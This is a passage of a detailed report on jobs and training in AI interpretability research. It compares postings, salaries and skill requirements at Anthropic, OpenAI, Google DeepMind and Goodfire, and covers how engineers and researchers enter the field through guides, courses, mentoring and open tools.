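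Other employers divide leadership differently. Goodfire puts most of it in one job, *Research Lead, Training* (2026), advertised at $400,000–600,000. The lead will set the research agenda for training models, hire and manage the people who carry it out, and answer for the results. When Google DeepMind set up a small applied interpretability group in early 2025, it told applicants that they would formally report to Neel Nanda, while a more junior researcher ran the group from day to day.

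### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI advertises one job where Anthropic has two. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* job combines publishing research on how networks represent things with building the infrastructure to study them at scale. The company looks for a PhD or research experience, at least two years of research engineering, and experience in AI safety, interpretability or "spiritually related disciplines".

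Google DeepMind asks for less experience. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, plus three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. It doesn't require experience in interpretability, which is one of the team's five priority areas for new hires, so someone who takes this job might not work on it.

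Google DeepMind's early 2025 post about applied interpretability describes the job more candidly than the formal postings do. The ideal candidate had experience in machine-learning engineering and had done some interpretability research on language models. The company expected new hires to spend about half their time on new research and half on implementing existing methods, although the balance would vary a lot. It warned that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD and that some of the engineering would be tedious.

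The post also describes an earlier project in which a team member added activation-based monitoring to Google's Gemini models. He had to solve "gnarly infrastructure issues" in the highly optimised inference code, and later projects can reuse the result. Goodfire had similar difficulty recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. Nanda's team had already moved away from sparse autoencoders and preferred simple probes where they worked. Moving away from sparse autoencoders doesn't seem to reduce a team's need for engineers, since Nanda's team still put engineering speed and excellence near the top of what it wanted in a new colleague.

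Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Interpretability of LLMs* (2025) asks for a PhD in machine learning, statistics or a related field, a strong publication record and engineering skills. The job is on a Seattle team that judges an explanation by whether it helps people control the model. Of the jobs compared here, this is the only one that strictly requires a PhD, since OpenAI accepts research experience instead.

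Goodfire hires engineers for work that is common at other AI companies. Its *Research Engineer, Training Infrastructure* posting, from November 2025, is for post-training, the further training that turns a network that only predicts text into a useful assistant. It requires four years of machine-learning engineering, at least two of them on large models, and lists familiarity with interpretability only as a preference. Goodfire's *Founding Research Engineer* role is closer to the work at Anthropic and involves pipelines for extracting, processing and visualising a model's internal representations, but interpretability experience is again only preferred.

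The table sets these jobs beside Anthropic's latest versions. The sample projects for some of them are duties, because only Anthropic lists projects.

| Employer and job | Date | Asked for | An advantage | Sample projects or duties | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer | April 2026 | 5–10+ years of software; Python | Large distributed systems; GPU programming | Garcon; shuffling petabytes of activations; a system for steering models | $315,000–560,000 |
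| Anthropic, research scientist | March 2026 | Research record; some interpretability; Python | None listed | Creating features and circuits; experiments on small and large models | $350,000–850,000 |
| OpenAI, researcher | June 2026 | PhD or research experience; 2+ years of research engineering | None listed | Publishing research; infrastructure for studying large models | $295,000–445,000 |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | July 2026 | Degree or equivalent; 3 years' experience; work with researchers | Safety research; training large models | Interpretability techniques; controls for AI agents | Not stated |
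| Google DeepMind, research scientist | March 2025 | PhD; strong publications; engineering with language models | Building whole systems | Research on understanding and controlling models | $141,000–202,000 |
| Goodfire, research engineer, training | November 2025 | 4+ years of machine-learning engineering; distributed training | Publications; interpretability | Post-training pipelines; evaluations | $180,000–350,000 |
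| Goodfire, founding research engineer | Undated | 5 years' experience; large models in production | Interpretability; open-source work | Extracting and visualising representations | Not stated |

Google DeepMind's top salary for a scientist with a PhD is below the minimum of every salary range Anthropic has offered for this work. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Google adds a bonus and equity, and its Seattle job could be for someone at an earlier stage. Every employer that specifies years of experience asks for at least two, and most ask for more.

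### Old text in new postings

Postings describe the candidates an employer hopes for, who may differ from the people it hires. Anthropic tells applicants to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, because not all strong candidates do. A programmer with three years of impressive work may well get an interview for a job that lists five years of experience as a requirement.

Employers also reuse their text for years. In April 2024 Anthropic warned prospective scientists that the field's first textbook was "years away", and it repeated the warning in June 2026. The June 2026 posting also described the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in 2025, as the team's most recent work. In January 2026, Anthropic's postings for engineers, scientists and managers all had the same stray quotation mark after a sentence about Haiku, so someone evidently pasted one paragraph into all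 three. Unchanged wording may therefore reflect only what someone on the team thought several years ago. A deliberate change, like the removal of the research requirement in March 2026, is better evidence.

Some of the wording is also salesmanship. In April 2024 Anthropic told prospective engineers that few things could accelerate its progress more than great infrastructure, and told prospective managers much the same about great managers.

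Copies on job boards can also mix parts of different postings. One copy is titled *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, but in it Anthropic appears to ask for a strong record of scientific research, which is a requirement for the scientist job. Either Anthropic used the same text for both jobs for a time, or the job board mixed them up. The dates and salaries for the autumn 2024 infrastructure job, the August 2026 job and Google DeepMind's two jobs also come from job-board copies.

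Job titles can also mislead. In *Join the team*, Anthropic explains that its research and engineering hires all share one title, Member of Technical Staff, and that all of its papers have engineers among the authors, often as first author. People may therefore do quite different work from what their posting suggested, and a research engineer hired in 2026 could end up running experiments.

### Whether the mix shifted

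An August 2021 interview suggests that Anthropic as a whole was already prioritizing engineers over researchers, before any turn from ideas to engineering that interpretability made in about 2024. At the time of the interview, the company had 17 employees, as many as its interpretability team alone would have in April 2024. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the three jobs Anthropic most needed to fill might not be the ones people expected, because two were in engineering and the third was in security.

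The first engineer would keep the company's cluster of processors running. Researchers were doing that work themselves, and Olah thought each hour a specialist spent on it would save them more than an hour. The second engineer would work out how to divide giant models among many GPUs and run them efficiently. That person needed strong engineering skills and could learn machine learning on the job.

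Olah also roughly estimated each engineer's value. Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on the cluster, and he thought either engineer could easily make it 10% more reliable or efficient. If the bill was $30 million (an invented figure within his range), a 10% improvement would be worth $3 million a year, nearly five times the highest salary the interpretability team offered engineers in 2024. The case for hiring such engineers gets stronger as spending on processors grows.

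By early 2022 Anthropic had about 35 people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, said the company was "very bottle-necked on engineering talent". She explained that running experiments on AI systems took a lot of custom software, and that many of the company's best engineers had never worked in machine learning before. She also said that the company made no strong distinction between research and engineering.

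Anthropic described engineering as its bottleneck two years before it described superposition that way, and it still described engineering as a bottleneck in 2026. A shortage that lasts this long is hard to attribute to one scientific result. It looks more like the normal condition of a fast-growing company that trains large models, and Anthropic may also emphasize it to attract engineers.

Neither interview covers interpretability separately from the rest of the company, and the team may have been an exception. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the team's early papers had needed relatively little engineering. The postings offer some evidence that the team turned toward engineering between mid-2023 and spring 2024. The scientist posting that first appeared in July 2023 described a plan to hire a few people and then slow down, and it did not mention scaling dictionary learning. By April 2024, the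 company was writing that it wanted research engineers "now more than ever", and it gave *Towards Monosemanticity* as the reason.

The evidence is stronger for a second change, in how the team divides its work. In April 2024 Anthropic's postings for engineers and scientists listed identical duties, and both ended with the statement "We do not have boundaries between engineering and research". The November 2024 copy of the manager posting no longer included the statement, and none of the company's 2026 interpretability postings has it. It was standard text for the whole company, so its removal may have nothing to do with interpretability. But the engineers' duties were specific to the team, and by March 2026 they overlapped with the scientists' only in building infrastructure and tools.

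Neither change shows the team's ratio of engineers to scientists, because one posting can lead to several hires or none, and Anthropic doesn't state how many people it hired through any of them.

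## Who can contribute

Contributing to interpretability requires a useful skill and some way of looking inside a model. For the newest commercial models, it also requires a job at the company that trained the model, or an invitation from it. The growth of engineering has made it easier to bring useful skills from outside the field, but has probably made early-career jobs harder to get. Its effect on access is less clear, because the companies that keep their models private have also released much of the software for studying open models for free.

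### Careers before interpretability

Anthropic tells applicants on its recruiting page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning and about half have PhDs. These groups may overlap a lot, since a physicist with a doctorate and no machine learning experience would be in both. The figures cover the whole company, but in June 2024 Anthropic listed backgrounds in neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualization and software engineering for the interpretability team alone. Most of these fields are sciences, so many of the people who were new to machine learning had probably done research before. The figures are weaker evidence about the chances of someone with no experience in either research or machine learning, although Anthropic adds that plenty of its staff never went to college.

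When his team was hiring in July 2023, Chris Olah wrote that most members had come from other careers, but that he wanted deep experience in science or engineering and some real engagement with interpretability, such as replicating a published result. One member had left astronomy about a year earlier, and another had paused a PhD to join. By March 2026 Anthropic no longer required research experience of its interpretability engineers, so his expectation of engagement with interpretability seems to have loosened for them.

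Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, came from applied machine learning. He had led AI at Insight Data Science, a company that trained data scientists, and had written a book on building machine-learning products. He told Latent Space that the book covered tasks like shipping a simple model to detect fraud and had little to do with his current work. At Anthropic he first worked on fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares a model for customers. He read interpretability papers on the side until he was interested enough to change teams.

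Ameisen thought interpretability was easier to move into than many fields because it is young and has few abstractions to learn. In his view, a newcomer who understands features and dictionary learning is "a long part of the way there". He disagreed with his interviewer's suggestion that research is worth more than engineering. He said that having an idea is often not the hardest part, and that few people can hand one to an assistant and wait three months for the results. He thought the most productive people find the shortest way to test their own ideas, which mostly takes engineering skill, and that this skill carries over between subjects. His own move into interpretability fits this description, though he already worked at the company.

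Joshua Batson, who leads the team's work on circuits, trained in pure mathematics and then worked on genomics and microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 lecture at Stanford, Batson said the team first tried to be clever about dictionary learning, which has a rich mathematical literature. After a few months it settled on a plain one-layer autoencoder, because "scaling was more important than being clever yet again". In this case a mathematician's training mattered less than the ability to run large training jobs. His years in biology may have been more useful. He argued that researchers should study a trained model the way biologists study an organism, as the product of a process that nobody directed in detail.

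All of these accounts come from people who got in, so they can't tell us how many others tried.

### Who gets the credit

Anthropic tells applicants that engineers are authors on all its papers, and often first authors. The papers don't give job titles, so outsiders can't tell how many authors are engineers. But the longer papers usually include a note on who did what, which is a better guide to contributions than job titles.

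Trenton Bricken, the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, argued within the team for sparse autoencoders and wrote the first implementation. He and Adly Templeton, the second author, then worked through the algorithms and settings, and their co-authors wrote that it was hard to convey how much work this took. Templeton also did the engineering needed to train on large numbers of tokens, with help from Bricken and Tom Conerly. Olah, Batson and Adam Jermyn, who were further down the author list, drafted most of the text.

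Conerly moved up the author list as the work grew. He was sixth in 2023, when he worked mainly on infrastructure and tools. In the 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet he was second of 26, and he and Templeton were the only listed core contributors. This supports Anthropic's claim, at least for the period when scaling was the team's main problem.

Engineers on the team also did research before that. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Olah and colleagues (2022), is about the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Nelson Elhage built Garcon, the tool the team used to collect the data. Elhage also trained some of the models, ran some of the analyses, helped draft the article and set up its interactive charts.

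Olsson and colleagues also used their contribution note to credit the people who had built Anthropic's training system, most of the company's technical staff at the time, because all the interpretability research depended on having models to study. Three years later, Ameisen and colleagues instead used the acknowledgements to thank the Systems team for supporting the cluster. Engineers who work on experiments seem more likely to become authors than engineers who keep the machines running. The infrastructure engineer that Anthropic advertised for in August 2026, whose listed duties included no experiments, could become an author or be thanked in the acknowledgements.

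The work looks more divided at Google DeepMind. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Mikulik and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, one of the company's large language models. Tom Lieberum led the project and did most of the experiments. Two colleagues wrote code for small models, which János Kramár then extensively redesigned for large ones. Kramár also wrote the original infrastructure for *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, in which Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined a model that drafts and revises a stretch of text instead of writing it word by word. Joshua Engels led that project and discovered many of the results.

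Specialists sometimes work outside their speciality, however. Callum McDougall built the visualization library for the DiffusionGemma study, but also discovered several of the model's behaviours, including its early prediction of its answer's length, and ran the final experiments for a whole section of the paper. He had earlier been an author on 2024 and 2025 papers from Anthropic, another of the largest interpretability teams.

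### Getting onto a team

Most of the engineering postings ask for years of software experience, the one requirement a recent graduate can't meet. Anthropic doesn't currently offer internships, and it asks rejected applicants to wait a year before reapplying unless their skills or experience change materially.

Location is another obstacle. In June 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had members in San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London, and it expected remote staff to spend about a quarter of the year in an office. The company now tells all applicants that most staff are in the Bay Area and that some who live further away come in for one week a month. It sponsors visas for eligible roles, so an engineer in Nairobi could apply, but would have to move or fly in about twelve times a year.

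Anthropic advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés, which gives people without a long career in software another way to stand out. The author lists of its papers are some evidence that this can work. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham led a paper, written outside Anthropic, that used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from a language model at about the same time as *Towards Monosemanticity*. By May 2024 he was an author, with Templeton and others, of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. That paper cited a post by Wes Gurnee on the errors that autoencoders leave behind, and a year later Gurnee was an author of *Circuit Tracing*.

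Gurnee was the first author of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper on the concepts a model can put into words. Liang (2026), a set of slides with the same title, lists the paper's 16 authors. They include Mateusz Piotrowski, who shared first authorship of the open circuit-tracer library with Michael Hanna, and Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the study that found simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders. Engels, who led the DiffusionGemma paper at Google DeepMind, co-authored the baselines study with Kantamneni. Publishing doubts about a method a company favoured evidently didn't stop Kantamneni or Engels from working at a leading lab.

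These cases are all successes, so they don't show what share of independent researchers get hired. They also depended on the researchers already being able to do publishable work. Someone with neither that ability nor five years of software experience has few ways in apart from fellowships and similar programmes.

People can also influence a team's work without joining it. Gurnee and colleagues had borrowed from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists associated with that theory, describe exchanging several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while Gurnee and colleagues' paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They needed expertise in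 another science, but no GPUs. However, Anthropic chose whom to consult, and few people have their standing.

### Which models outsiders can study

Researchers need a model's parameters and machines that can run the model and handle its activations. Engineering skill does little to help them get the parameters. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's, so nobody outside the company can record Claude's activations, whatever their skill or budget. Staff may also need help, and the Chinchilla team thanked two colleagues for helping it work with DeepMind's language models and for accepting the modifications that interpretability required.

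With open models, who can contribute depends mostly on cost. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing needed to train a cross-layer transcoder, the expensive kind of dictionary used to build their attribution graphs, on two of Google's open models. The dollar figures below assume a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
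| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 | about $525 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 | about $9,600 |

These estimates leave out storage and the failed runs that usually precede a good one, so the real cost would be higher. Many university groups could still afford the smaller run, and some the larger. At the same price, Goodfire's recording of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking would have cost only about $1,200. The hard part was writing the software, and a group with a modest budget and one excellent systems engineer could do more than a richer group without one. The growth of engineering has narrowed access to that extent, because which open models academic groups can study now depends on a skill they don't usually hire for.

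Outsiders can avoid much of that work by using what others have built. With Google's released autoencoders, they don't need to store petabytes of activations. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced free cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, along with a two-part video course on attribution graphs hosted by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. Researchers can use these transcoders with the circuit-tracer library to make their own graphs.

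Free software helps only if it works on the model someone wants to study, and the ready-made transcoders are mostly for small models. Hanna, who worked on the library as a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, wrote in a fellowship statement that most interpretability studies rely on custom setups, and that the most robust techniques are brittle and hard to use, so people turn to less reliable ones.

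The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project based at Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared machines. Researchers can send in code that reads or changes the models' activations, much as Garcon allows inside Anthropic. They write this code with a library called nnsight, which also works on their own computers. Groups that use the service don't have to buy GPUs to run these models, but it can only host models whose parameters are available.

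Even methods that avoid dictionaries benefit from people who know how to make a GPU run efficiently. Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through a model's neurons, which requires no extra training. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing attribution graphs automatically, includes a faster version of their code. The changes are ordinary engineering. The developers replaced nnsight with simpler code for collecting neuron activations, removed unnecessary waiting between GPU operations, combined several gradient calculations into one and spread the examples over several GPUs. They tested the new code on Llama 3.1 8B and report that it makes larger models practical.

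### What small groups have found

Small groups helped develop the sparse autoencoders that led Anthropic to advertise for engineers. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already published an interim report on using them to find features in a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group for concentrating on the method when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several. Cunningham's group then used it on a six-layer model and found the features much easier to interpret than neurons.

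Work on transcoders also passed back and forth between Anthropic and other researchers. Anthropic researchers had proposed the idea without exploring it. Researchers outside the company then trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, a model that runs on a laptop, and used them to trace circuits. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic named that work as one of the two closest to their own, and extended the design across layers for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers outside a large company could therefore work out whether the method was worth scaling, though scaling it up took a large company.

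Small groups can also check what larger ones publish. Shortly after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda, who wasn't part of the Anthropic team, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and found that many of its features were interpretable. He also found that more than half of the features were active less than once in 10,000 tokens, and that nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. He couldn't interpret that direction, but it reappeared when he trained again from a different random start. Bricken and colleagues published his comments with their paper, and he released two autoencoders and a tutorial so that others could continue the work.

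More recently, researchers on a one-week project tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model whose true circuit they knew. An example from Batson's lecture helps explain the problem they found. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first represents Texas and then Austin. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer, so the transcoder could learn to go straight from Dallas to Austin, giving the right answer but leaving out Texas. The sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts because they use fewer features. The researchers found this in the toy model and saw preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models. With very little computing, they raised a serious doubt about a method that took Anthropic far more computing to develop.

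Other small projects have been more limited. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes an attempt to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers had done largely by hand. Giuseppe Birardi conceived the work, ran the experiments, built the demonstrations and wrote the first draft, while Gonçalo Paulo supervised. A cloud company provided some of the computing. Their pipeline sends a model short prompts that keep a concept fixed and vary its context, then uses the responses to infer what each feature represents. The accompanying post, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion parameters, and low confidence that it extends to larger models or long chains of reasoning. Birardi and Paulo had not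 yet checked their interpretations by altering the features, probably mainly for lack of time, since the check doesn't require a frontier model.

*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) is about how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. It came out of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers time on the company's processors, provided the computing power.

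*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), from the Math AI Lab at the University of Washington, needed even fewer resources. The team used Google Colaboratory, a notebook service that anyone can open in a browser. Nanda had earlier worked out how a small transformer learns addition on a clock face, and Bilal Chughtai had generalised the result to other groups, which are sets of operations that can always be undone. The Washington team extended this to multiplication where some steps can't be undone. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 4 times 3 and 4 times 6 both give 12, so the answer doesn't reveal which number we started with. A mathematics department is a good place to study this, and the work doesn't require a larger model.

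Ameisen said that many interpretability papers use open models, some of which run on a MacBook. He was encouraging people to enter the field, but the record supports him. Small groups can't use the companies' private models, or very large dictionaries unless someone releases them, but they can still find new methods and faults in old ones.

Some questions depend on model size. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large production models, and they don't know whether smaller ones have a comparable workspace of concepts that the model can report. Their method needs little compute, however. Once someone has computed a matrix for each layer of a model, reading out the concepts takes one multiplication per layer, with no dictionary to train. A university group could investigate this question with a few open models of different sizes.

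## How people are trained for the work

Anthropic tells applicants that the people it interviews tend to have either a lot of engineering experience or very little, and likewise for research experience. It designed its interviews around this and advises engineers to apply as engineers because they will do much better that way. Presumably few applicants are strong in both, so most training for interpretability consists of teaching people whichever skill they lack.

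### Retraining in two directions

In April 2025 Sam Zimmerman wrote a short guide for Anthropic, *So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, with advice for different groups. He explained that the field needs a mix of skills that many common careers don't provide.

Senior engineers, in his account, already have the technical depth and the habit of thinking about whole systems. They usually need to study the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the difficulties of basic science. In most software work someone can specify what a correct program does, but in research the code can run perfectly and the experiment can still give a misleading result, or address a question that wasn't worth asking.

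Zimmerman wrote that academic researchers, by contrast, often haven't worked in fast-moving teams or in the large, complicated codebases that experiments at a company require. He advised them to learn the breadth of what Python can do and to write clean code that runs reasonably fast. For practice, he suggested fixing bugs, adding features or writing tests for established open-source projects, because more experienced developers will comment on the work. Contributors get, for free, the kind of code review that a company's engineers get every day. Many of these projects label some tasks as suitable for a first contribution.

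Anthropic refers candidates for its research scientist job to the guide because it expects its scientists to write code too. Zimmerman was writing for people the company might hire, and he gave no figures on how many people had made either change or how long it took.

### Nanda's learning path

Neel Nanda's guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, is for people learning on their own. He last updated it in September 2025. His main advice is to learn as little as possible before starting research, and to fill the gaps as the research exposes them. The path has three stages:

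1. Learn the basics for at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
3. Work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each one, review what happened and switch to something else unless the project is going very well.

A full-time learner would begin serious projects after about two months. The basics include linear algebra, writing a small language model from scratch, and four techniques: linear probes, sparse autoencoders, reading the text that most activates a neuron or feature, and activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Learners need to know how to use a sparse autoencoder but not how to train one, so they skip the training jobs that took up much of the engineering at Anthropic and Google.

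One of Nanda's exercises is to make a model sound happier. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through a small model such as GPT-2, and records the activations halfway through. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf{h}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf{s}_i$$

Here **h**ᵢ is the activation for a happy prompt and **s**ᵢ the activation for a sad one. If the averages were (3, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2, 0), the vector would be (2, 0, 0, 2). The learner adds some multiple of this vector to the model's activations while the model generates text, then has another model rate how happy the text seems. Nanda warns that the activation on a prompt's first token is abnormal, so the averages should leave it out, and that the results depend heavily on the multiple, so the learner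 has to try several. Including the first token or trying only one multiple would not produce an error message, so the exercise teaches some of the scientific habits that Zimmerman wanted engineers to acquire.

Nanda orders the skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they got something right:

| Skill | Time until feedback |
|---|---|
| Writing, running and debugging experiments | Minutes to hours |
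| Understanding the concepts; writing up results | Days |
| Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction | Weeks |
| Having good research ideas | Months |

The slowest of these skills to learn are the core of what he calls research taste, meaning good intuitions about which problems and experiments will turn out well. He told 80,000 Hours in a second interview that beginners shouldn't worry about research taste and should learn the faster skills first. He compared the learner to a neural network that needs plenty of good training data. Short projects supply more of it, since a year fits 26 two-week sprints but only three four-month projects.

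Nanda also suggests ways to get data faster. Before meeting a mentor, a learner can write down what they expect the mentor to say about each question, then ask about any surprises. Someone without a mentor can read a paper's introduction and predict its methods and main results before reading on. Nanda credits Chris Olah with inspiring these exercises.

### Why the path needs little compute

Nanda thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because the teaching material is good, the feedback is quick and the work takes only modest computing power. Beginners can start in a free browser notebook and later rent a GPU. They can use the nnsight library to study very large models that someone else hosts.

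Small models also suit the fast pace he recommends. When researchers are exploring and don't yet have a hypothesis, he recommends making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments allow it. A learner who waits a day for a training run gets one result in the time another gets dozens. He therefore tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing, such as training cross-layer transcoders.

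This argument is convincing for learning to run experiments, but it doesn't extend to jobs in the largest teams. Nanda acknowledges that his curriculum prepares people for independent research, which is often enough for academic groups, but that most industry labs expect much stronger engineering.

The training path has lasted longer than some of the research topics. As of July 2026, the guide still had its September 2025 date, although Nanda had added a note in December 2025 pointing to newer posts on his more pragmatic approach to research. An earlier guide of his, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, had much the same aim of teaching readers to load a model and run "quick and dirty experiments", and gave criteria for when they could skip a step. By 2025, however, he was warning newcomers off several once-popular subjects, including small models trained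 on arithmetic, which he had worked on himself, and minor refinements to sparse autoencoders. A newcomer who had learned to design good tests would have lost less from this change than one who had spent a year mastering those refinements.

### Courses, mentoring and fellowships

For the first month, Nanda sends people to ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall, who later led the work on Gemma Scope 2. Learners build a language model, practise with software for inspecting its activations, and use patching to find which parts of the model affect an answer. Nanda marks some chapters as essential and tells readers to skim or skip the opening section of the autoencoder chapter. *How to Be an AI Safety Research Engineer*, a guide to the wider field, calls ARENA the gold standard. The guide also recommends Git, which tracks changes to shared code, and Docker, which packages a program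 so that it runs the same way on any machine.

Participants in MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, typically work full-time for several months, write a paper and meet a more experienced researcher every week. Nanda, who runs part of the programme, told 80,000 Hours that he takes eight new people about every six months, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. That comes to six hours a week for four projects, though he said he is bad at getting people to move on and had about 16 at the time.

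He uses these meetings for things that take him little time but would be hard for the participants to do themselves, such as judging which experiment to run next or whether to drop a project. Writing their code would take him far too long. He often doesn't read it either, and said "I just hope it's not full of bugs." Participants therefore get regular lessons in research judgement but have to learn engineering mostly from each other or from their own mistakes. He also selects people who can already work fairly independently.

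Nanda reports that people who are new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months of joining him. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, and about seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. Several others had gone into important government or regulatory roles. That is a good rate for a field this small, but some of the 50 were still in the programme, and nobody knows how many would have got such jobs without it. Even applying can be useful, since many applicants new to the field spend a weekend on a small project of their own.

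Fellowships inside a company can put more emphasis on building things. Participants in Anthropic's fellows programme led the development of the free library for attribution graphs, which other researchers now use. That work is closer to an interpretability engineer's job than writing a paper with one-off code.

The PhD is the oldest form of training and the one Nanda has the most doubts about, though he has never done one and admits he is biased. He objects that it takes four to six years. He also objects that supervisors vary widely and that the most famous may have the least time for students. He thinks students should leave early if a better research job comes up, and says engineering is often hard to learn in a PhD and easy to learn in industry. But a PhD gives people unusual freedom to develop their own research agenda, which industry managers are less likely to allow.

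### Skills that are hard to practise outside

Nanda distinguishes two kinds of engineering. In academic or independent research, quick, rough code in a notebook is often enough. Technology companies also need people who can work in a codebase that hundreds of others are changing, where nobody can keep the whole system in mind and an engineer has to know when to dig into someone else's code. He thinks this is much harder to learn without working at such a company. The short puzzles that many companies set in interviews are a poor guide to engineering skill, though newcomers often equate the two.

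The difference affects hiring. Nanda writes that one of the most common reasons his team turns down seemingly promising researchers is that their engineering isn't strong enough. The table lists the main skills in the job postings and how someone outside a large laboratory can learn them.

| Skill employers want | What an outsider can practise | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on a model's activations | ARENA exercises and short projects on open models | Companies' private models |
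| Work in a shared codebase | Contributions to open-source projects | A company's internal code and the colleagues who know it |
| Training on many GPUs | Short runs on rented machines | Stable jobs on thousands of chips |
| Pipelines for petabytes of activations | The same method on a small dataset | The full volume and the failures that come with it |
| Changing activations in a fast inference server | Open models on open-source servers | The software a company uses for its own models |

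Running a job on several GPUs is the easier of the two large-scale skills to practise. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, ten hours on eight GPUs would cost $200. That is enough time to divide a small autoencoder's features among the GPUs, break something and find out why. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that debugging is a large part of this skill, because a badly trained network usually performs poorly without giving an error message.

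One commenter on Nanda's guide agreed that people without much machine-learning experience should avoid heavy computing, since they waste money and wait too long between experiments. But the commenter thought that fine-tuning a model on several GPUs builds tacit knowledge that companies look for. The commenter also warned against confusing a founder who has access to a million-dollar cluster with a person who can run and debug jobs on one.

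Almost no individual could afford to store a petabyte, which would cost $20,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. But the method scales down well. Someone could record 100 gigabytes of activations, from about 7 million tokens at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and limit each shuffling job to 100 megabytes of memory. Both numbers are a thousand times smaller than in the example of Anthropic's shuffle, so the number of jobs is the same. On a disk that reads one gigabyte a second, the naive method would spend about 28 hours reading, and the three-pass method about five minutes.

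A learner who did this would understand the algorithm as well as anyone, but wouldn't have dealt with machines that fail halfway through a job or with other teams competing for the same disks and processors. People can get that experience in jobs unrelated to interpretability. In its March 2026 posting for engineers, Anthropic says that training dictionaries is much like the first stage of training a language model, with stable jobs running across thousands of chips. The people best prepared for its infrastructure work may therefore be those who have built systems for ordinary AI products, and they can learn about features afterwards.

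### Learning on the job

Nanda says he has no great advice for gaining deep engineering skill, beyond working in larger codebases and learning to cope. He recommends pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together, because an experienced programmer can pass on knowledge that nobody has written down. A newcomer can see, for example, where a colleague looks first when a job fails.

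Companies also expect people to learn by doing both research and engineering. Anthropic tells applicants that its engineers do a lot of research. Staff can also change teams, as Emmanuel Ameisen did when he moved from fine-tuning to interpretability. How much someone learns depends on the team. Nanda warns that some managers want a new hire "to just be an engineer" and others allow research only on a fixed agenda. He advises candidates to ask a manager's current staff, in private, how much time the manager gives them and what they would change.

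Teams can also reduce how much engineering their researchers need to learn. Google DeepMind's safety group has set up a small team under Vikrant Varma to speed up everyone else's research. Nanda said the team had been very effective, and that a good engineer could make a big difference there with almost no knowledge of research or machine learning. Anthropic has a new infrastructure group with a similar purpose, which it describes as making secure access to its newest models "low-friction for every researcher".

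Such teams let a scientist run an experiment on a very large model without understanding how it is spread over the processors. They may also reduce the chances to learn, because scientists who never see the system fail won't find out how it works, and engineers who only maintain it may never have to interpret a result. A company that relies on shared tools probably has to deliberately let people do both jobs, whereas people in a small team would have to do both.

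### Which to learn first

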